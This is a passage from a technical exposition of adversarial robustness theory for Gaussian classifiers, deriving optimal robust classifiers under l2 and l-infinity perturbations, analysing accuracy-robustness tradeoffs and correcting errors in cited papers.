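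Theorem 2 also gives bounds on λ, but they contain an error. The derivation sets the average squared perturbation equal to ε instead of ε², so the bounds imply that λ grows like 1/√ε as the budget ε shrinks. The correct rate is 1/ε, which means that halving a small budget roughly doubles λ instead of raising it by about 40%. The formula for Σ_r does not depend on these bounds.

Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018) had already derived the formula, in different notation, in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*. Their problem did not involve adversarial examples. They wanted to estimate Σ⁻¹ from too few samples, and they protected the estimate against every Gaussian within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the Gaussian fitted to the sample. (The Wasserstein distance here is the smallest root-mean-square distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other.)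 That fixed distance corresponds to ε.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove the result for every positive budget, whereas Ilyas and colleagues prove it only for budgets below some unspecified threshold. They show that λ is at most √(tr Σ⁻¹)/ε, which agrees with the corrected growth rate, and that the condition number falls steadily toward 1 as the budget grows, though the ordering of the variances never changes.

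### A budget that holds only on average

Theorem 2 solves a problem that limits the average squared length of the perturbations, whereas the original problem limits each perturbation separately. A linear map moves outlying inputs further than central ones. In the running example with ε = 0.5, about a third of inputs move further than 0.5.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the change and argue that it stops mattering as the number of features grows, because the lengths of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors vary little around their average. This argument requires many directions to share the perturbation, but the adversary prefers low-variance directions, and there may be few of them. Suppose 999 features have variance 1 and one has variance 0.0001. For a small budget, the low-variance feature accounts for about 91% of the average squared perturbation, and the perturbation's length varies nearly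 as much as it would in one dimension.

For a spherical Gaussian, the size of the discrepancy follows from a calculation by Pope and colleagues, who keep the limit on each input. The worst change is then a step of length ε directly away from the mean. Refitting leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by a factor 1 + α, which depends on ε and the number of features. When the variance and ε are both 1, the factor is 3.60 in one dimension and 1.717 in ten. With a limit only on the average, it would be 4 and 1.732, so the approximation is already good with ten equal directions.

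Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, claims that fitting with an ℓ2 limit on each input is equivalent to the Wasserstein problem of Nguyen and colleagues in any dimension. The derivation uses a single multiplier λ for all inputs, although each input needs its own. The one-dimensional factors of 3.60 and 4 are a counterexample. The worst-case loss in the Wasserstein problem is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss with a limit on each input, because an attack that satisfies the limit on every input also satisfies the limit on the average.

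Two conclusions of Theorem 2 still hold under the original budget. For any fitted covariance, the worst-case loss is convex in the fitted mean and symmetric around the true mean, so the true mean still minimises it. Every fitted variance also still exceeds the true one, because the adversary always pushes outward. Only the formula for Σ_r becomes approximate.

### Robust training as a prior

Ilyas and colleagues see robust training in this model as imposing a prior, an assumption that people bring to the data, rather than as a way to classify better. Under this prior, a classifier should not rely heavily on features whose metric differs much from ℓ2, and the budget sets how far the prior overrides the data. They also describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. In the running example, the second feature is the better predictor, and it counts as non-robust only relative to a budget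 that people chose.

They do not regard the loss of accuracy as inevitable. They draw a two-dimensional problem with fully separated classes. Standard training finds a boundary that is accurate but easy to attack, while robust training finds one that is both accurate and robust. A reviewer for the conference that published the paper by Ilyas and colleagues called the theoretical analysis interesting and illustrative but very simple, and asked how far it generalises.

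The formula for Σ_r fits the idea of a prior, since a larger budget moves the covariance toward a multiple of the identity and the weights toward the mean direction. But the formula does not imply that the prior must express a human preference. Nguyen and colleagues derive the same covariance to guard against sampling error, so in their problem the move toward the identity compensates for limited data. Their radius can shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of samples n grows.

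In the spherical case, adversarial training can make the likelihood more robust without changing any of the classifier's decisions. With ten features, unit variance and a budget of 1, one round of the training that Pope and colleagues analyse reduces the damage an attack does to the average log-likelihood from 3.6 to 2.1, but it also lowers the average log-likelihood on unperturbed inputs by 0.6. If two such Gaussians form a classification problem, the rule is sign(μᵀx) before and after training, because multiplying all variances by the same factor does not change the direction of the weight vector.

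Pope and colleagues also report that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + α each round, reaching (1 + α)ᵐ after m rounds. This happens only if each round perturbs data that earlier rounds already perturbed. In the usual form of adversarial training, each round starts from the original data. The worst-case perturbation then does not depend on the fitted variance, so the second round changes nothing.

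When the variances differ, the robust fit changes the direction of the weight vector, but it may change it too much. It inflates the variances by amounts that do not depend on μ, so it reduces the weight of a low-variance feature whether or not the adversary can cancel that feature's mean shift. If the second feature of the running example has a mean shift of 1, twice the budget of 0.5, the standard classifier's robust error is already almost zero. The robust fit raises this error to 0.13% by cutting the ratio of the second weight to the first from 50 to 2.4. The ratio that minimizes robust error is about 25.

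## The best possible classifier under ℓ2 perturbations

The robust likelihood fit comes close to the lowest possible error on some problems but not on others, because the loss it minimises does not depend on which label the classifier picks. Minimising the robust error directly looks harder. Without an adversary, the best classifier picks the likelier label at each point separately. Under attack, the label at one point also matters for inputs up to a distance ε away, so, as *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* points out, the best label can no longer be found point by point. For two Gaussian classes, the problem still has an explicit solution, the robust Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible robust error when the data distribution is known.

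### Shifting the class means

Suppose the adversary ignores individual inputs and moves each class as a whole, the one at μ by −z and the one at −μ by +z. The result is again a pair of Gaussian clouds with covariance Σ, now centred at ±(μ − z). The most damaging shift brings the centres as close together, in Mahalanobis distance, as the budget allows:

minimise (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

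The robust Bayes classifier is simply the standard classifier for the shifted clouds, sign(wᵀx) with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

and its robust error is Φ(−√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))). Bhagoji and colleagues proved this for every norm, and Dan and colleagues later gave the simpler statement used here. No other classifier does better, even one with a curved boundary.

The first half of the proof gives a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier. The adversary can shift whole classes, and the worst attack does at least as much damage as this shift. Any classifier's robust error is therefore at least its ordinary error on the shifted classes, which is never below Φ(−√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))).

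It remains to show that the linear rule reaches this bound. Because z minimises the distance, moving from z toward any other allowed shift z′ cannot reduce it. The squared distance changes at the rate −2(μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z′ − z), which must not be negative, so

wᵀz′ ≤ wᵀz for every z′ within the budget.

So z is also the perturbation that moves the score furthest, and wᵀz = ε‖w‖*. The robust error of a linear rule depends on wᵀμ − ε‖w‖*, which here equals wᵀ(μ − z) = wᵀΣw. Dividing this by √(wᵀΣw) gives √(wᵀΣw), so the robust error is Φ(−√(wᵀΣw)). This equals the lower bound because wᵀΣw = (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z).

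For isotropic data and ℓ2 attacks, *Provable tradeoffs* gives a different proof that explains geometrically why a curved boundary does not help. The adversary in effect expands each region of wrong answers by ε in every direction. Among all regions with a given probability under an isotropic Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded this way. This argument requires both assumptions, while the mean-shift proof requires neither.

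Dan and colleagues call twice the remaining Mahalanobis length the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio:

AdvSNR = 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)).

The lowest possible robust error is Φ(−AdvSNR/2), so two problems with the same AdvSNR are equally hard under attack, whatever their covariances and norms. With no adversary, AdvSNR is the Mahalanobis distance between the class centres. This distance is 12 in both of the 100-feature problems described earlier, but the attack reduces AdvSNR to 0 in one and only to 10.8 in the other. AdvSNR also affects how fast a classifier learned from samples approaches the lowest robust error.

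### Pairs that no classifier can separate

Bhagoji and colleagues derived the Gaussian result from a theorem about any two distributions. If an input from one class lies within 2ε of an input from the other, the adversary can move both to the same point, and no classifier can then label both correctly. Let p be the largest fraction of pairs that can be this close when the inputs of the two classes are matched one to one. Every classifier fails on at least one input in each close pair, so its robust error is at least p/2.

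Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the best matching makes this bound exact. Finding that matching is an optimal transport problem in which the goal is to minimize the fraction of pairs more than 2ε apart. For Gaussian classes, the best matching shifts each Gaussian toward the other by z and pairs inputs where the shifted Gaussians overlap.

The general theorem also gives bounds for real images. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three collections (handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10) and computed the best matching under ℓ2 attacks. Adversarially trained networks had higher robust errors than the bound. The gap widened as the budget grew, and it was especially large on CIFAR-10. Some of the gap may come from the small sample, because 4,000 images lie further apart than the full population would, which lowers the bound.

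### The ridge term

Under an ℓ2 budget, z has length ε and points along w, so z = τw for some number τ. Substituting this into Σw = μ − z gives (Σ + τI)w = μ, so

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ fixed by τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε.

The robust classifier is Fisher's discriminant with a constant τ, the ridge term, added to every variance. Unlike the small-sample correction, τ does not vanish with unlimited data. The weights w minimise half the variance of the score y wᵀx, minus the score's mean, plus τ/2 times the squared length of w. Kumano describes the solution as a compromise among these three quantities.

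Along an eigenvector of Σ with variance s, the adversary cancels a fraction τ/(s + τ) of the mean shift. This fraction is close to 1 when s is far below τ and close to 0 when s is far above it. As τ grows from zero to infinity, each fraction rises from 0 to 1 and the length of the adversary's total shift rises from 0 to ‖μ‖, so every budget below ‖μ‖ corresponds to exactly one value of τ.

At ε = 0, τ is zero and the formula gives the standard classifier. As ε approaches ‖μ‖, τ grows without limit, the differences between variances stop mattering, and w turns toward the mean direction. In the same limit, the robust error approaches 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

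Unlike the variance inflation in the robust likelihood fit, τ depends on μ as well as on Σ and ε. In the running example, τ ≈ 0.256 for a budget of 0.5, but it would be only about 0.01 if the second feature's mean shift were 1 instead of 0.3.

*Provable tradeoffs* proves that, for isotropic data, minimising the worst-case value of any strictly decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss, gives a linear rule the same direction as minimising the robust error. The reasoning extends to any covariance. The label times the score is still Gaussian under attack, and for any fixed variance, a decreasing loss is lowest when the mean is highest. The direction that gives the highest mean does not depend on the loss. The likelihood loss of Ilyas and colleagues leads to different weights because it is not a function of the label times the score.

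### The running example solved

With μ = (2, 0.3), Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and ε = 0.5, the solution is

τ ≈ 0.256, w ≈ (1.59, 1.13).

The worst shift is z ≈ (0.41, 0.29), which moves the class centres to about ±(1.59, 0.011). This reduces the distance between the centres by 96% along the second feature and 20% along the first. The second feature originally contributes 9 of the 13 units of squared Mahalanobis length, but after the shift it contributes only 0.013 of 2.55. AdvSNR falls from 7.2 to 3.2.

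The attack that defeats the standard classifier is very different. It puts almost the whole budget into the second feature, which would be wasteful against the robust rule because a step of 0.29 already removes nearly everything that feature contributes.

The table gives the best rule for several budgets and compares its robust error with that of two fixed rules, the standard classifier and w = μ. The standard classifier has a clean error of 0.016%, and w = μ has a clean error of 2.0%.

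| Budget ε | τ | Second weight ÷ first | Clean error, best rule | Robust error, best rule | Robust error, standard rule | Robust error, w = μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.016% | 0.016% | 0.016% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 10.1 | 0.020% | 0.24% | 0.28% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 5.3 | 0.077% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.71 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 71% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.31 | 1.8% | 14.8% | over 99.9% | 15.1% |
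| 2 | 87 | 0.15 | 2.0% | 49.1% | over 99.9% | 49.1% |

At a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1, the standard classifier is almost as good as the best robust classifier. When ε is small, the directions of the two classifiers differ by an amount roughly proportional to ε. Because each classifier is optimal for its own objective, the loss from using it for the other objective grows only with the square of ε.

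The weights change most between budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. At a budget of about 0.15, τ reaches 0.01, the variance of the second feature, and the adversary cancels half of that feature's mean shift. At budgets of 0.5 and above, using the mean direction gives a robust error within a percentage point of the best possible. At 0.5, though, it raises clean error from 1.4% to 2.0% without lowering robust error.

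### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Switching from the standard classifier to the best rule for a budget of 0.5 cuts the robust error from 71% to 5.5% but multiplies the clean error by almost 90. More data would not remove this increase, because both rules already use the exact distribution.

Kumano's results show that, for any positive budget below ‖μ‖, one rule minimises both standard and robust error exactly when μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ, meaning that all the directions along which the class means differ have the same variance. Along an eigenvector with variance s, the standard weight is (s + τ)/s times the robust weight. The two weight vectors therefore point the same way only if this factor is the same for every eigenvector along which μ has a nonzero component. Since τ is positive, this requires those eigenvectors to have equal variances. Kumano also proves that the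 best direction for each error is unique among linear rules, so when the two directions differ, the rule that minimises one error does not minimise the other.

Isotropic data always meet the condition, but anisotropic data can too. If the second feature of the running example had no mean shift, μ would lie along the first axis, and the rule that uses only the first feature would be best at every budget. The clouds would be just as elongated, and the attack would still raise the error, but no other choice of weights would lower it.

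With correlated features, the condition applies to the eigenvectors rather than the individual features. Suppose that only the first of the two neighbouring pixels described earlier (variance 1, covariance 0.9) differs between the classes, with μ = (0.5, 0). The standard weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The second pixel contains no class difference, but subtracting it removes brightness variation shared by both pixels. The mean difference has equal components along the cloud's long and short axes, so accuracy and robustness conflict. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.61). The robust rule subtracts less of the second pixel, and so leaves in more of the shared variation, because an adversary could exploit the subtraction by brightening one pixel and darkening the other.

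Among linear rules, the best compromises between clean and robust error are the robust solutions for budgets smaller than ε. If w is scaled so that the score has variance 1, the clean error depends only on wᵀμ, and the robust error only on wᵀμ − ε‖w‖. A weighted average of these two quantities, with weight θ on the second, is wᵀμ − θε‖w‖, which is the quantity that the robust solution for budget θε maximises. In the running example, the rule built for a budget of 0.3 has a clean error of 0.59% and a robust error of 7.0% when the adversary's budget is 0.5. Compared with the rule built for a budget of 0.5, its robust error is 1.5 percentage points higher, but its clean error is less than half as large.

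### Unequal classes, unequal covariances and a third class

Bhagoji and colleagues assume two equally common classes with the same covariance. The first assumption is easy to drop. If a fraction π of inputs has label +1, the best rule for the shifted clouds is

sign(wᵀx − q/2), with q = ln((1 − π)/π),

and both halves of the proof work as before with the same z and w. *Provable tradeoffs* proved the isotropic ℓ2 case by the expansion argument and extended it to some other covariances. The mean-shift argument covers every covariance and norm.

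Class imbalance creates a conflict between accuracy on clean and attacked inputs where there was none, because the threshold moves even if the direction of w stays fixed. *Provable tradeoffs* illustrates this with isotropic data of variance 1, a mean of length 1, a budget of 0.5 and 20% of inputs in the positive class. The standard rule predicts the positive class when an input lies more than 0.69 along the mean direction, while the robust rule uses a threshold of 1.39. The standard rule errs on 11.2% of clean inputs and 20.8% of attacked ones, compared with 13.7% and 18.6% for the robust rule. On attacked inputs, the standard rule is therefore worse than always predicting the larger class, which errs on 20%.

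The problem is harder when the covariances are unequal, because the best boundary for the shifted clouds is generally curved, and moving every input in a class by the same amount is not necessarily the worst attack against it. The transport theorem still determines the lowest robust error but gives no formula for it. *Provable tradeoffs* cites a solution for one-dimensional data with unequal variances and an analysis of the ordinary optimal classifier in higher dimensions. In that analysis, if the smallest variance of one class tends to zero while the covariances remain strongly unequal, almost all inputs of that class lie close to the boundary.

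A third class also breaks the proof. *Provable tradeoffs* considers three equally common classes on a line, centred at −1, 0 and 1 with variance 1, and a budget of 0.3. It considers only rules that split the line into at most three intervals, one for each class, and gives 56% as the lowest robust error, which is the error of the rule with boundaries at ±0.5. A rule that splits the line at 0 and never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error, about 49.5%. The paper's conclusion still holds after this correction, but only narrowly. However the adversary shifts the three means, the best classifier for the shifted classes errs on at most 48.6% of inputs, so the lower bound still falls below the error of the best interval rule. With two classes, each class has only one boundary to cross, so the adversary can shift all its inputs in the same direction. The middle of three classes has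 a boundary on each side, and the adversary gains by pushing some of its inputs left and others right.

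## The best possible classifier under ℓ∞ perturbations

An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by the full ε at once, whereas an ℓ2 adversary's changes share a single limit on their combined size. The mean-shift theorem holds for both, so the best classifier is again w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the allowed shift that brings the class centres closest together. With independent features, however, the best classifier against an ℓ∞ adversary discards weak features instead of shrinking their weights gradually.

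### A threshold for each feature

When Σ is diagonal, the squared distance that the adversary wants to reduce has one term per feature, (μᵢ − zᵢ)²/σᵢ², and the budget limits each zᵢ separately. The adversary therefore moves each feature's mean toward zero by ε, or all the way to zero if the mean shift is smaller than ε. The best weights are

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0) / σᵢ².

Statisticians call this operation on μ "soft thresholding". *Provable tradeoffs* shows that it gives the best linear classifier for isotropic data. The mean-shift theorem extends the result to every diagonal covariance and shows that no curved boundary does better.

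A feature gets zero weight if its mean shift is at most ε, however small its variance. But under ℓ2, the adversary never cancels a mean shift completely, so the feature always keeps some weight. The table applies the ℓ∞ formula to the running example, with μ = (2, 0.3) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01).

| Budget ε | Best weights | Clean error, best rule | Robust error, best rule | Robust error, standard rule |
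|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 30) | 0.016% | 0.016% | 0.016% |
| 0.1 | (1.9, 20) | 0.019% | 0.29% | 0.33% |
| 0.2 | (1.8, 10) | 0.067% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | (1.75, 5) | 0.30% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.3 | (1.7, 0) | 2.3% | 4.5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 2.3% | 6.7% | 80% |

Once the budget reaches 0.3, the best rule uses only the first feature, so increasing the budget further doesn't change its decisions or its clean error. At a budget of 0.5, the best ℓ2-robust rule still gives the second feature 0.71 times the weight of the first.

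If a feature's mean shift exceeds the perturbation budget, its variance still determines how useful the feature is. Suppose the second feature had a standard deviation of 0.001. A budget of 0.29 would reduce its mean shift to 0.01, which is still ten standard deviations, so the robust error would be practically zero. Increasing the budget to 0.3 would eliminate the shift and raise the robust error to 4.5%.

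Close to the threshold, giving up a little robustness improves clean accuracy a lot. Against an adversary with a budget of 0.3, the rule built for a budget of 0.25 has a robust error of 5.1%, about 0.6 percentage points above the minimum. Its clean error is 0.30%, compared with 2.3% for the rule built for a budget of 0.3.

### Correlated features

If the features are correlated, the squared distance no longer splits into separate terms. Finding z becomes a quadratic programme, the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints:

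minimise (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) subject to −ε ≤ zᵢ ≤ ε for every i.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues derive the conditions that identify the solution. With w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

- if wᵢ is not zero, then zᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ);
- if wᵢ is zero, then zᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε.

The adversary therefore shifts every feature that affects the score by the full ε. The same weights minimise ½wᵀΣw − wᵀμ + ε‖w‖₁. The last term is the penalty used in lasso regression, which often sets some weights to exactly zero.

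Take the two neighbouring pixels from earlier, with variance 1, covariance 0.9, μ = (0.5, 0) and standard weights proportional to (1, −0.9). If the robust weights have the same signs, then z = (ε, −ε), and solving Σw = μ − z gives

w = (0.5 − 1.9ε, 1.9ε − 0.45) / 0.19.

The second weight is negative, as assumed, when ε is below 0.45/1.9, or about 0.237, and zero when ε is above that. At ε = 0.2, the weights are proportional to (1, −0.58), and the robust error is 36.7%, compared with 39.2% for the standard rule and 38.2% for the first pixel alone.

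The simple threshold would have removed the second pixel at every budget, since its mean shift is zero. It can also keep a feature too long. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues plot a four-feature example with μ = (1, 2, 3, 3.4) in which the extra clean error of the robust rule has kinks at three budgets. Solving the conditions puts the kinks at about 0.23, 2 and 2.8, where the first, second and third weights reach zero. The threshold would keep the first feature until the budget reached 1, its mean shift. The standard rule gives this feature a small negative weight, only to subtract variation that it shares with two other features, and under attack that subtraction stops helping at a small budget.

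### Many weak features

Under ℓ∞ attacks, a classifier can be non-robust even without an anisotropic covariance. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an example from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is about 3/√d.

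A single weak feature is only weakly correlated with the label, but the average of all d weak features has mean ηy and variance 1/d. With η = 3/√d, the mean of this average is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign on more than 99% of inputs. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which shifts the mean of the average to −ηy and gives it the wrong sign on more than 99% of inputs.

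No other way of using the weak features avoids the problem. On clean data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones 5% of the time, and a very accurate classifier has to side with the weak ones in these cases. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label, so the strong feature disagrees with them 95% of the time. The classifier receives the same kinds of input as in the clean disagreements, sides with the weak features again, and is now wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

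δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, for any perturbation budget below 1.

The attack does not depend on the classifier, since it moves every weak feature against the label. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

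A Gaussian version of the construction shows how it relates to low variance. It replaces the second feature of the running example with 10,000 independent features, each with a mean shift of 0.03 and a variance of 1. Together they contribute 10,000 × 0.03² = 9 to the squared Mahalanobis length of μ, as the old feature did, so the clean error is still 0.016%. Their average has a mean shift of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is equivalent to the old feature at one tenth of the scale. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 raises the standard rule's robust error to 92%. The best rule under this budget drops all 10,000 weak features and has a robust error of 2.6%.

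Every direction in this example has the same variance. An ℓ2 budget of 0.06 would raise the robust error only to 0.020%. The ℓ∞ budget raises it much more because it allows much longer steps in some directions than in others. Moving one feature by 0.06 is a step of ℓ2 length 0.06, but moving all the weak features by 0.06 is a step of length 6.

The same effect explains the difference between Dan and colleagues' two 100-feature problems. In the first, every mean shift equals the budget of 0.6, so soft thresholding reduces them all to zero and no classifier beats guessing. In the second, soft thresholding leaves the only useful feature with a mean shift of 5.4.

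Tsipras and colleagues also looked for a threshold in real data, using linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. The researchers then trained ordinary classifiers on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. With few pixels, these classifiers were more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results agree with the formula for independent features, although it is only a rough guide because pixels are correlated with one another.

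### When the standard rule is already the most robust

For equally common classes, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give the exact condition under which one rule minimises both clean and ℓ∞-robust error. There must be a constant c, at least as large as ε, such that

- every feature with a nonzero standard weight has μᵢ = c · sign(wᵢ), where w = Σ⁻¹μ;
- every feature with a standard weight of zero has |μᵢ| ≤ c.

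The two weight vectors can be parallel only if z is a multiple of μ. Since z has size ε on every feature that the rule uses, μ must be equal in size across those features.

For independent features, the condition requires only that all nonzero mean shifts have the same size, whatever the variances. Under ℓ2, the variances must be equal and the shifts can have any size. With μ = (0.3, 0.3) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the standard weights are (0.3, 30), which are also the best weights against every ℓ∞ budget below 0.3. With μ = (2, 0.3) and isotropic data, the standard rule is best against every ℓ2 budget but not against ℓ∞ budgets.

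The clause about zero weights applies to correlated features. If the two neighbouring pixels had μ = (0.5, 0.45), the second pixel's shift would be exactly what we would expect from its correlation with the first. Both the standard rule and the robust rule would give that second pixel zero weight.

A problem with equal shifts can still be hard. In the first of Dan and colleagues' two problems, the standard rule is the best possible at every budget below 0.6, yet its robust error rises to 50%. Accuracy and robustness conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' construction because it includes a stronger feature that a classifier could use instead.

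Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider the equal-shift condition too strict to hold in practice. They obtain the same condition for any data distribution, not just Gaussians, when a linear classifier with weights of bounded ℓ2 norm minimises the average of −y wᵀx.

### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

If the rules usually differ, the next thing to know is how much clean accuracy the robust one gives up. Let M be the Mahalanobis length of μ and s the vector of signs of the standard weights. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues define

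C = sᵀΣ⁻¹s − ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖₁² / M²

and prove that the robust rule's extra clean error is at most

Φ(−M + 2Cε²/M) − Φ(−M).

C is the squared Mahalanobis length of the part of s, the adversary's preferred shift, that is perpendicular to μ, so C is zero when s points along μ. The bound requires equally common classes and ε ≤ M²/(2‖Σ⁻¹μ‖₁). If ε is also at most M/(2√C), a simpler but looser bound proportional to ε² holds. For independent features whose mean shifts are all at least ε, the paper also proves a lower bound proportional to ε².

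In the running example, C is about 22. At a budget of 0.2, the bound on extra clean error is 0.077 percentage points, and the actual extra error is 0.052. The bound applies only to budgets up to 0.203, though, and at 0.3 the extra error is 2.3 points.

The theorem covers budgets up to half of M²/‖Σ⁻¹μ‖₁, the budget at which the standard classifier's robust error reaches 50%. It therefore shows that defending against an adversary sacrifices little accuracy when the adversary is too weak to push the standard classifier to that error.

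A small ε does not guarantee a small loss either, because C can grow with the number of features. With the 10,000 weak features, C is about 3,000. Setting ε to 0.03, or 3% of a feature's standard deviation, then raises the best rule's clean error from 0.016% to 2.3%.

### Unequal classes

For the standard rule, equally common classes are the hardest case. When one class is rarer, its frequency helps the classifier to guess, and the clean error falls. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that the clean error of the robust rule can do the opposite and rise as the classes become unequal. This happens exactly when

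ε‖w‖₁ > ½ wᵀμ,

with w now the robust weights, which means that the attack removes more than half of the average score. (They state the condition in an equivalent form.)

In the running example, this requires a budget above 1. At a budget of 1.5, the robust rule uses only the first feature and misclassifies 2.3% of clean inputs when the classes are equally common. If 20% of inputs have label +1, its clean error is 5.4%. The error peaks at about 6% when one input in eight has label +1, then falls as that label becomes rarer.

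The rise comes from the threshold. The robust rule is designed for class centres that the adversary has moved from ±2 to ±0.5. With the centres this close together, the first feature has to be large before the rare class becomes the better guess. When the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the rule predicts +1 only if the first feature exceeds 1.39. On clean data, 27% of the rare class falls below that value.

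### The larger losses of trained networks

Adversarially trained networks lose far more clean accuracy than one might expect from the ε² bound. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

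The loss of clean accuracy also grows at a different rate. Tsipras and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 architecture with several perturbation budgets ε. Its clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each doubling of ε multiplied the loss by about 2.2, whereas a loss proportional to ε² would have quadrupled.

The theorem does not apply to these networks, even as an analogy. The ordinary network classified only 1% of images correctly under attack with the smallest of these budgets, so all three budgets are well beyond the range in which the standard classifier still works. In addition, the theorem compares two rules that use the exact data distribution, while a network learns from a limited number of images.

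Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues see the small theoretical loss as a sign that current training methods fall short of what is possible. They also cite measurements by Yang and colleagues (2020), who found the classes in standard image collections far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust. Like the transport bounds for real images, these measurements rest on a finite sample, which exaggerates the separation. Tsipras and colleagues argue instead that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can lie in the data itself. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, but lowered it once there were enough of them. If a shortage of data were the only cause, we would expect the reverse, although robust training might need far more images than these collections contain.

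Bunzel's figures show that at least part of the loss is avoidable. The 98 models trained for the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 trail the best ordinary model by 12.0 points on average, but the ten most robust trail it by only 5.9. All 98 use the same images and budget, so the difference must come from their design and training. Nobody has established how much of the remaining 5.9 points is unavoidable given the data.

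## Why the input gradient turns toward the class-mean difference

Adversarial training changes a network's accuracy and also its input gradient, the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to its input. For an image classifier, the gradient has one entry per pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture called a saliency map. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that this picture looks like noise after ordinary training but highlights features that matter to people after adversarial training. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of work on robustness, reports the same change in networks made robust by other methods.

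Adversarial training makes input gradients more readable, although its objective does not reward readability. To study why, Kim, Seo and Jeon, in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, trained three small neural networks to separate two Gaussian clouds in the plane: one on the original points, one against a weak adversary and one against a strong adversary. The first network's boundary tilted along directions in which the data vary little, so its adversarial examples left the clouds. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and the stronger adversary reduced it more. The perturbations then moved points toward the other class.

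The Gaussian model explains this result. A linear classifier's gradient is proportional to its weight vector w at every input, even if the output is an increasing function of the score, such as a probability. So the gradient turns toward μ when w does.

### The worst mean vector

Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training reduces the largest angle that any mean vector can make with the resulting weights. With Σ_r as the covariance from their robust likelihood fit, their Theorem 3 states that

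min over μ of cos(μ, Σ_r⁻¹μ) > min over μ of cos(μ, Σ⁻¹μ).

To see what determines these minima, write sᵢ for the variance along the i-th eigenvector of Σ and aᵢ for the component of μ along it. The shares pᵢ = aᵢ²/‖μ‖² add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Let X be a random number that equals 1/sᵢ with probability pᵢ. Then wᵀμ = ‖μ‖²E[X] and ‖w‖ = ‖μ‖√E[X²], so the cosine of the angle between w and μ is

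E[X] / √E[X²].

It equals 1 if X takes a single value, and it falls as X varies more relative to its average.

Suppose that X lies between m and M. Then (X − m)(M − X) is never negative, which gives E[X²] ≤ (m + M)E[X] − mM. Putting this bound into the formula and minimising over E[X] gives a smallest cosine of 2√(mM)/(m + M). In terms of the condition number κ = M/m, this is

2√κ / (1 + κ).

The expression falls as κ rises. The robust fit lowers κ because it inflates small variances by a larger proportion than large ones, and the theorem follows. (The strict inequality requires an anisotropic Σ. For isotropic data both sides equal 1.)

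For κ = 100, as in the running example, the smallest cosine is about 0.198 and the largest angle is about 79 degrees. The mean vector that reaches this angle has shifts only along the longest and shortest axes of the cloud, in proportion to the standard deviations there. For Σ = diag(1, 0.01), one such vector is μ = (2, 0.2), which gives w = (2, 20). Both features then predict the label equally well, but the first has nearly all of the mean shift and the second has nearly all of the weight. The running example has an angle of 78 degrees because its mean vector, μ = (2, 0.3), is close to this worst case. After a robust fit with a budget of 0.5, the condition number is about 4.8 and the angle is at most 41 degrees for any mean vector.

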